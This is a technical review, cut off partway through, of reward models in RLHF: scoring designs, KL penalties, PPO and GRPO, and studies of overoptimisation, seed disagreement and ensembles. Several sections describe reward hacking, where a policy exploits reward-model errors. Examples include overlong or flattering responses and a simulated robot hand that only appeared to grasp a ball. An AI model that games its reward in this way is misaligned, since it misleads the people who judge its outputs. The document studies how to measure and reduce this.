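# Stability and out-of-distribution generalisation of reward signals in RLHF, compared across reward model designs

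## Reward models in RLHF, and what makes their signal stable or general

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about its answers. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one for the model to imitate, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely come down to one correct response. Developers therefore collect comparisons, fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022, and the method has since become standard (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

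The second model is the reward model. In Go, the rules supply the reward by determining who wins. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that text generation has no built-in equivalent. Developers therefore have to learn a reward from data, and the result is only an estimate of quality. Its scores may change for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a reworded sentence, and they may stop tracking quality once the language model writes text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Many developers now build reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict, partly because they hope this will make the reward steadier and more reliable on unfamiliar text. Whether it does depends a good deal on how steadiness is defined.

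### From comparisons to scores

RLHF starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good answers. This model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model under training, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Annotators then mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model to many thousands of these pairs. In the last stage, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. This stage repeats many times, usually with the reward model frozen.

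To make the usual kind of reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and add one that produces a single number, r(x, y). This is a scalar reward model. Annotators never supply such numbers, only choices, so training needs a link between the two. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, provides it:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

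Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model implies an 82% chance that an annotator prefers A. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, training will push the two scores closer together or swap their order.

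The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding 10 to both does not change it. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, and a score of 2.0 does not by itself mean that a response is good. The offset can also differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A reward model could add 10 to the score of every response about cooking and nothing to responses about law without changing its loss.

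Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that the reference label favours. The label may come from a human choice or from the scores of a more trusted model. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

### From scores to a trained policy

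If the policy simply maximised the score, it could drift far from sensible text and into regions where the reward model is wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy. Write π for the policy under training and π₀ for the starting policy. Training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses that π itself writes. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly and grows as they part. For instance, take a prompt with only two possible responses, each of which the starting policy writes half the time. If the trained policy writes one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, about 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The coefficient β sets the price of each nat.

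In the exact solution to this objective, given by Liu, Shi and Sun, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how reward errors affect the policy. With β at 0.1, if the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, that response's probability relative to a correctly scored one is too high by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the change is an improvement.

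In practice, most RLHF uses one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy and makes them more or less probable according to their advantage, which is how much better they scored than a separate value network predicted. PPO clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to limit how much each update changes the policy.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, if four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1.5 for the first response and −0.5 for each of the others.

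Subtracting the group mean cancels any offset that a prompt adds to all its scores, which suits a score without a fixed zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the size of the differences, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages, 1.5 and −0.5, as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 (implementations often add a small constant to the divisor, but it barely changes these values). If the extra 0.01 was noise, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would a real difference of 1. If all four scores tie, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no preference for one response over another. This is a real risk with judges that grade on a coarse scale.

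### The designs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) provides a reward without a separate scalar reward model, by fitting the policy directly to preference pairs. It rearranges the exact solution above to express the reward of a response as β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. A DPO-trained policy and its starting policy are therefore enough to compute an implicit reward.

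A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write and gives its verdict as text or as the probability of a verdict word such as "Yes". People also call it a judge, particularly when it is a general-purpose language model prompted to give an assessment.

| Design | Input | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Prompt and one response | One number | Pairs of preferred and rejected responses |
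| Implicit | Prompt and one response, for both the DPO-trained policy and its starting point | Scaled log-ratio of the two probabilities | Preference pairs, which train the policy directly |
| Ensemble | Prompt and one response, for several reward models | Mean score, sometimes less a penalty for disagreement | Usually the same pairs for every member, with different random seeds |
| Generative, without explanation | Prompt, one or two responses, request for a verdict | Verdict word or its probability | None for an off-the-shelf judge; otherwise examples with correct verdicts |
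| Generative, with explanation | Prompt, one or two responses, request for reasons and a verdict | Written reasons, then a verdict or score | As above, often with critiques from a stronger model, or reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts |
| Rubric judge | Prompt, one or two responses, list of criteria | Verdict for each criterion or one overall score, often with reasons | As for other generative models; the criteria come from people, another model or the judge itself |

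The rows overlap, since a rubric judge may or may not generate an explanation and an ensemble can consist of judges. Some judges compare two responses and pick the better one, which is awkward for PPO and GRPO because both need a number for each response. Pairwise verdicts can also be cyclic, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) rate generative reward models as usually generalising better than scalar ones. The direct comparisons they tabulate come from tests in which a reward model picks or steers solutions to mathematics, science and coding problems while the model that writes the solutions stays fixed. These tests are useful evidence about selection, but they don't show what happens when a policy adapts to the reward model over a whole training run.

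### Four meanings of "stable"

In the simplest sense, a reward signal is stable if the same input gets the same score on a second call. A scalar model with fixed weights does this, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A judge that samples its explanation can give different reasons the second time and reach a different verdict. Researchers measure repeatability by making identical calls at the sampling settings that training will use, then recording how often the verdicts agree or how widely the scores spread. The spread has to be compared with the score gaps between competing responses. A standard deviation of 0.3 is harmless when the responses in a GRPO group score 3 points apart, but it obscures the differences between them when they score 0.1 apart.

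Reward models trained with different random seeds can fit the same preference pairs equally well and still disagree about responses that resemble none of them. The seed determines the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Seed stability can be measured by training several copies with different seeds and comparing their scores on the same responses. The comparison must use rankings or score differences, because each copy's scores can have a different zero point. It should also include text from a trained policy, where the preference data constrain the copies least.

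A reward model's signal should also be stable under rewording. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning and quality of a response, the score should hardly change, and the better of two responses should still score higher. The natural measures are the size of the score change and the share of pairs whose ranking flips. Both depend on the quality of the paraphrases, because an edit that drops a caveat, for example, changes the response and justifies a different score.

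The last sense is that the score should keep the same relation to quality throughout policy training. A fixed set of responses cannot test this, so researchers track two scores during training, a proxy reward used to train the policy and a more trusted gold reward used only for measurement. They record both at intervals, often against the KL divergence from the starting policy. If the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls, the policy is overoptimising the proxy. The gold reward often comes from another model, because human ratings at every checkpoint cost too much, so that model's errors also affect the measurement.

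A reward model can do well on some of these and fail badly on others. For example, a reward model that counts words returns the same score on every call, comes out the same from every seed, and gives paraphrases of equal length the same score, but a policy trained on it would learn to write needlessly long responses. Conversely, a judge whose scores vary randomly around the right answer may still train a decent policy, because random errors tend to average out over many samples, while errors in a consistent direction accumulate.

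### Prompt shift and policy shift

A reward model generalises if it stays reliable on inputs outside its training distribution. Inputs can fall outside that distribution for two different reasons.

Prompt shift comes from outside the training loop, through new topics, tasks or annotators. Liu, Xu and colleagues report a finding by Zeng and colleagues that a reward model trained on mathematics carried over fairly well to physics and chemistry but much less well to psychology and history. With new annotators, the reference labels themselves change. The standard Bradley–Terry model treats all annotators as if they shared one set of preferences, so a drop in accuracy on a new population may only reflect disagreement between people. To measure prompt shift, researchers test the reward model on domains, tasks or annotator groups held out of its training data.

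Policy shift occurs because the policy learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Training therefore selects the new inputs for true quality plus the reward model's error, rather than sampling unfamiliar text at random. Suppose a policy can write 1,000 different responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores all of them correctly except one, which it overrates by 5 points. The average error is 0.005. A random pair includes the overrated response only 0.2% of the time, so the error can lower pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Policy training can still make the policy write that response more often than any other. Getting a high reward through the reward model's mistakes is called reward hacking. Liu, Shi and Sun list its usual symptoms as repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated text.

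Published tests of "out-of-distribution" accuracy often mix prompt shift with policy shift or capture neither cleanly. Levine and colleagues, whose figures Liu, Xu and colleagues cite, measured a reward model at 72.3% accuracy on familiar prompts and responses. Accuracy fell to 70.29% when the prompts were translated into other languages, and to 65.69% when some words in the responses were replaced with random ones. The model was evidently more sensitive to the change in responses, but random words are a poor stand-in for policy shift because they don't come from a policy trained to increase its reward. Measuring policy shift faithfully requires sampling responses from the policy at several points in its training, labelling them afresh and checking the reward model against those labels.

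### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

A single accuracy figure on a fixed test set is weak evidence of any of the four kinds of stability. The test scores each pair once, so it cannot show whether a second call would agree. The figure describes one trained copy of the reward model, and two copies that each reach 80% can disagree on as many as 40% of the pairs if they make mistakes on different pairs. The test set contains only one wording of each response, and other models wrote those responses before the policy under training had changed.

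*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that which reward model looks more accurate can depend on the responses used to test it. The researchers used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth for labelling preference pairs. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and responses from the policy they were about to train, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback reached 76.2% accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs and 58.7% on the policy's own responses. The one trained only on the policy's responses reached 63.0% on UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% on the policy's responses. Choosing between them by UltraFeedback accuracy would therefore have selected the reward model that was worse on the text it had to score. Across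 the experiments, reward models with high accuracy on the dataset and low accuracy on the policy's responses were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

Accuracy on the right responses is still not enough, because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues built a sixth reward model that ranked every response exactly as the ground truth did, giving it 100% accuracy, but squeezed the scores together. Its reward variance (the spread of its scores over responses the starting policy is likely to write) was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five ordinary models after normalisation to a common scale. The policy improved markedly more slowly under the perfectly accurate model than under less accurate ones. They also prove that, as reward variance shrinks, the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at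 least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, however accurate the reward model is.

That sixth model is artificial, and it accounts for some of the more surprising results. After one pass through the prompts, accuracy on UltraFeedback had a correlation of −0.51 with the gain in ground-truth reward, while variance had a correlation of 0.83. Razin and colleagues caution that the negative sign depends on which reward models are compared. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Their training algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward but doesn't divide by the group's spread, as GRPO does, so the slowdown may look different under GRPO. Accuracy still matters, because although a less accurate reward model could bring faster gains at first, with longer training the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

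Other experiments also suggest that a more accurate reward model does not reliably produce a better policy, though they reveal less about the cause. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality in a synthetic setting, and reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that, in tests of relevance, factuality and completeness, moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. The link is also weak in best-of-n selection, which involves no policy training because the reward model only picks the top-scoring of n finished responses. Perfect accuracy on those responses would guarantee the best choice, but Liu, Xu and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues found rank correlations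 between −0.4 and 0.4 when they compared best-of-n results with benchmarks such as RewardBench, a widely used set of response pairs.

A reward model's usefulness depends on the policy it trains, so even a better test set could not capture it in a single score. Razin and colleagues took four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9 and used each to train several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. Which reward model produced the largest ground-truth gain depended on the starting policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score spread its rewards most widely for every policy, and training with it increased its own proxy reward the most, but the ground-truth reward did not rise correspondingly.

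## Scalar reward models under optimisation: the gold-reward experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the practice of measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward from a large reward model instead of human annotators. Much later work uses the same design.

### A reward model in place of the annotators

The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. A starting policy, in most runs a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of responses to instruction prompts, and the researchers marked whichever response the gold model scored higher as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train scalar proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies, to imitate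 the gap between human preferences and what a reward model can learn. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture.

Because reward scores have no fixed zero, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold gain of 1 equals one standard deviation.

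They optimised against the proxies in two ways, by PPO and by best-of-n selection. Best-of-n changes which responses come out, and its KL divergence from the starting policy has an exact formula. Rank the starting policy's possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the share of them that score below a given response. Under the starting policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Keeping the best of n samples multiplies the density at u by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected responses gives

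KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

provided no two responses tie. The reward model's scores drop out of the calculation, so n alone fixes the distance. It is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

As optimisation went on, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves describe the gold reward well if d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures the distance:

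best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b·d)

PPO: gold gain = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a controls the early rise in gold reward, and b controls the later decline. Both values depend on the optimisation method and the reward model, and the researchers fitted them to the measured scores.

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope of the best-of-n curve, a − 2b·d, reaches zero at d = 2, where the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. This distance corresponds to a KL of 4 nats, and solving the formula above for n gives about 147.

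| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, increasing the number of samples from 147 to 1,000 reduces the gain by under 5%. Increasing it to 22,000 reduces the gain by a quarter, and eliminating the gain would take about 24 million samples.

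Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new scores accurately. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they say it probably does not hold there.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the PPO formula peaks further out, at d = e³, about 20, or a KL of roughly 400 nats. The fitted coefficients differ between the methods, so that figure illustrates only the shape of the curve, but in the experiments PPO also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement and the same amount of overoptimisation. Best-of-n can only choose among responses the starting policy already writes, whereas each PPO step builds on the one before, and part of the resulting change is unrelated to reward. A KL of 10 nats therefore represents quite different amounts of optimisation under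 the two methods. The two look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL, though PPO starts with a wider gap between proxy and gold and peaks at a higher gold reward.

These curves average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" at n = 10 (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). At n = 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). At n = 30,000 it picked a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

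Random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain why the average falls. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, with both averaging zero. Among responses with proxy score c, the average gold score is then

c × (gold variance) / (gold variance + noise variance)

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, half a point of gold score, and the rest is noise. A higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average, so noise alone would never make the gold-score curve turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the proxy's failures on text unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may reward length without limit, even when extra length no longer helps. This is policy shift, and they interpret the coefficient b as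 largely a measure of it.

### Larger models, more data and a KL penalty

Larger proxy reward models are more robust to optimisation. With the policy and the data held constant, the coefficient b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, for both methods. For PPO, the coefficient a hardly changed with proxy size, so almost all the benefit of a larger reward model was that the gold reward declined later and more gently.

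More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size barely beat chance, and training repeatedly on the same comparisons did not make up for the shortage. Averaged over proxy sizes, validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons (guessing gives 0.693). Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. However, all their proxies were trained on responses from the same policy. When Razin and colleagues varied the source of the responses, accuracy on a standard test set was a poor guide to performance under optimisation.

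Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy began at a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This comparison covers only two sizes.

The KL penalty, the usual safeguard against overoptimisation, did little in these experiments. Gao and colleagues varied its strength in PPO runs where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. A penalty raised the proxy reward attainable at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that KL. It made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping the run early would have done. Since the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they switched it off for all their other PPO runs. They warn that the result may be sensitive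 to training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the policy's drift even without a penalty.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the height of the peak. Their reasoning starts from a simplified world in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Combined with a similar limit from the KL divergence, this gives

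gold gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt at hand. With σ and p both at 1, a thousand comparisons cap the gain at 3.9 and a million cap it at 5.4. With only a thousand, any KL beyond 7.6 nats raises no ceiling and invites overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues checked the dependence on M with more recent models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold gain, log M explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. For this proxy, the data are therefore much stronger evidence against fast growth than for either logarithmic form. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that flipped about a third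 of the labels. They selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written and trained no policies, so they have not tested their rule on a policy whose responses change during training.

### Why low error on training data does not carry over

A short inequality limits how far a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves. Let e be the reward model's error on a prompt and response, meaning its score minus the true reward. Let w be the number of times more probable that prompt and response are under the trained policy than in the reward model's training data. An average under the policy is then an average over the training data with weights w, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits the product:

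average of |e| under the policy = training average of w·|e| ≤ √(training average of w²) × √(training average of e²)

The chi-squared divergence, written χ², is the training average of (w − 1)². Because w itself averages 1 over the training data, the average of w² is 1 + χ², which gives

mean absolute error under the policy ≤ √((1 + χ²) × training mean squared error)

With a training mean squared error of 0.01 and a χ² of 24, the limit is √(25 × 0.01) = 0.5. An error that is typically about 0.1 on the training data could average 0.5 on the policy's responses.

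An ordinary case reaches this limit exactly. Suppose 4% of the training responses flatter the user, and the reward model overrates each of them by 0.5 but scores everything else perfectly. The mean squared error is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. If the policy then learns to write only flattering responses, in the same relative proportions as in the training data, each becomes 25 times more probable, χ² is 24, and every response the policy writes is overrated by 0.5. The policy's KL divergence from the training distribution is only log 25, or about 3.2 nats.

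For best-of-n, where the starting policy also supplied the training responses to the same prompts, the average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The training error can grow by a factor of up to the square root of this average, which is 8.6 at n = 147 and 105 at n = 22,000. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, a training error of 0.1 gives a limit of 10.5 at n = 22,000, which is larger than the entire reward range and so guarantees nothing.

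Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a closely related limit for rewards between 0 and 1. Their limit is on the size of the average error, where positive and negative errors can cancel, but the same proof applied to |e| gives the version above. They also show that √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of a factor for prompt shift and a factor for policy shift at the worst prompt. Two moderate shifts can therefore compound. If new prompts contribute a factor of 2 and the changed policy a factor of 2.5, the error can grow to as much as five times its training value.

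Their full result covers the gap between the score a developer measures and the objective the developer cares about. This gap includes reward error, sampling error from using a limited number of prompts and responses, and error from clipping, which caps the log-ratios used to estimate the KL penalty. Developers often clip because a few extreme values can make training unstable. A tighter cap reduces noise but changes the objective, and more data does not remove that change. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend relaxing the cap as the number of prompts and responses grows.

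The inequality gives only an upper bound on the error a policy will encounter. It requires the training distribution to give some probability to everything the policy might write. A developer can't simply compute the bound, because preference pairs don't reveal the mean squared error against the true reward. But a developer can lower it by reducing the error on the existing data or by collecting data closer to what the policy now writes.

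### When a KL penalty fails in theory

The limit above depends on χ², which can be large even when KL is small. A policy can stay very close to the initial policy on average and still give a little probability to responses that the initial policy almost never produced. How much this can raise the average reward depends on how large the rewards for those responses can be, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) set out to prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

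A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. For example, a response from the starting policy might score above t with probability 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. If the policy changes so that one in a thousand does, the average reward rises by at least about 1. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then about 0.001 × log(1,000,000), which comes to 0.013 nats after a small correction. If instead one response in a million scores above a million, the reward rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of only about 0.00003 nats.

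With a light tail, the same two changes require more than a small KL divergence. If the probability that the reward exceeds t is e^(−t), each change requires about 1 nat, because the log-probability of exceeding t falls as fast as t grows.

If heavy-tailed reward error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed while true quality is light-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet their responses are no better. A KL penalty cannot rule these policies out, though the theorem does not show that training will find them. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound.

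Existing reward models seem to have light-tailed rewards, which is the safer case. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's rewards were close to normally distributed, though its rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with a high reward. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it cannot rule out a heavy tail elsewhere.

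Gao and colleagues, however, saw gold rewards fall without any sign that the proxy's errors were heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, proxy errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only for responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then go to responses in that range with large positive errors, so stronger selection never raises quality above it. The errors in this example are not heavy-tailed. A reward confined to a fixed range, such as a grade from 1 to 10, cannot be heavy-tailed either, but it can still fail when error depends on quality.

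### Refreshing the reward model as the policy moves

If the trouble comes from the policy leaving the training data behind, an obvious remedy is to gather new comparisons on its current responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their PPO curve implies for this, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds

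b · d · log k

to the final gold reward. With b = 0.25 and d = 10, two rounds add 1.7 and four add 3.5. Each extra round brings less than the one before. The part of the shortfall that comes from plain noise, which sits in a, does not improve at all.

They did not test the prediction. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates this kind of retraining, again with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold reward, but it never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from its original starting point in every round was the most robust choice, though it somewhat limited how far the policy could improve. Restarting also breaks the assumption that distances add up, so these results do not directly confirm the formula.

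Full retraining is slow, and new human labels are expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates a small part of the reward model at every training step without new labels. As the policy processes a response, it computes vectors called hidden states, one for each token. R2M passes the last layer's hidden states to the reward model through a small attention module, which mixes them with the reward model's own summary of the response. The mixture is almost entirely the reward model's summary at first, and the hidden states gain weight as training proceeds.

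The method builds training pairs by labelling the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. A second term in the loss pushes the scores within a group apart, because they tend to bunch together late in training. Only the attention module and the final scoring layer change, which keeps the extra computation low.

Huang and colleagues tested R2M mainly with GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is similar to GRPO, but it subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group and does not divide by the spread. The team reported length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language-model judge compares answers with those of a reference model. With RLOO, R2M raised the win rate from 28.4% to 34.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and from 21.9% to 24.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate of a smaller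 policy rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

The control runs support the idea that the hidden states matter. When they were replaced with random noise, the Llama policy reached 25.4%, below the 28.4% it reached with an ordinary frozen reward model. Updating the scoring layer on the same kind of self-made pairs, but without hidden states, gave 31.0%. On the summaries, this version reached 66.9%, which was worse than the frozen reward model. This shows that self-made labels can be risky, because training on a pair that the reward model has ranked wrongly strengthens the mistake.

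It is less certain whether R2M reduces overoptimisation. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy, but these fixed pairs do not include the responses the policy wrote late in training. The policies also earned higher rewards and moved further from their starting points than with a frozen reward model, but the higher rewards are weak evidence because the reward model was itself changing. The final win rates are better evidence that the policies improved. A gold reward tracked throughout training would show whether the downturn came later, but Huang and colleagues do not plot one in their main comparisons.

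### The gold reward is also a model

A gold-reward experiment treats the gold model's score as the true measure of quality. If the gold model and the proxy share a bias, such as scoring long answers too highly, a policy that exploits it will raise both scores and the experiment will record an improvement. Shared biases are plausible here because Gao and colleagues built the gold model and all the proxies on the same architecture. They name correlation between reward models as one reason these results might not carry over to human feedback.

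A heavily optimised policy can also produce text outside the gold model's training distribution. The gold model was trained on human comparisons of earlier models' responses, and the policy's text may be unlike any of them. The gold score is therefore least certain late in training, where the gold curve falls. Part of the measured decline could be error in the gold model, and the gold score could also fail to show real declines.

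Labels from a gold model are also cleaner than human labels. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no annotator disagreement or mistakes. They had tried sampling the labels at random according to the gold scores, but the results were noisier. The turning points they measured therefore shouldn't be used as KL limits for a system trained on human feedback. The general shape of the curve is better supported, since they saw visually similar results in a second setting, web-based question answering. A 2026 experiment repeated the design with language-model judges in place of the scalar models, but its gold standard was still a model rather than people.

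A gold model that agreed perfectly with human labels would still have one source of error, because annotators sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually doing so. The people comparing its attempts preferred the ones that looked right, so a gold model trained on their choices would have scored the false grasps as successes.

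## Reward models trained from different random seeds, and ensembles of them

Researchers can find a reward model's errors by comparing it with a more trusted model, as in the gold-reward experiments, or by retraining it from a different random seed and looking at where the copies disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used the second method with hundreds of reward models, then tested whether combining several of them makes reward hacking harder.

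### Equal accuracy, different choices

The first task was summarising Reddit posts and the second was replying helpfully in a conversation, both with human preference labels. The third was summarising news articles without contradicting them, and its reward model learned from labels that mark whether one text follows from another.

For each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), the researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch. The five differed only in their random seed, which set both the initial weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Some pairs of reward models shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning, while others also differed in pretraining.

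The 25 copies had similar accuracy on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and the standard deviation did not exceed 1.2 points for any task or model size.

The models differed much more in which summaries they chose. When two of these 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of the same 64 summaries, they agreed 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% of the time if they did not, compared with under 2% by chance. Some of the disagreement may be over summaries of nearly equal quality, so the scores are more informative. Picking the best of 64 samples, rather than taking a single one, raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 according to the model that picked. Models with the same pretraining scored the chosen summaries at 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored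 them at 2.35. About a ninth of the apparent gain disappeared under a reward model with a different fine-tuning seed, and about a quarter under one with a different pretraining seed. Using larger models did not eliminate this difference.

Reward models trained from different seeds disagreed more as reinforcement learning progressed, because the policy adapted to the particular reward model used to train it. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most sharply under a weak KL penalty, and was lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one.

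### Three ways to combine the scores

If copies make different mistakes, a combination of them should be harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k of k reward models into one reward:

mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ · variance

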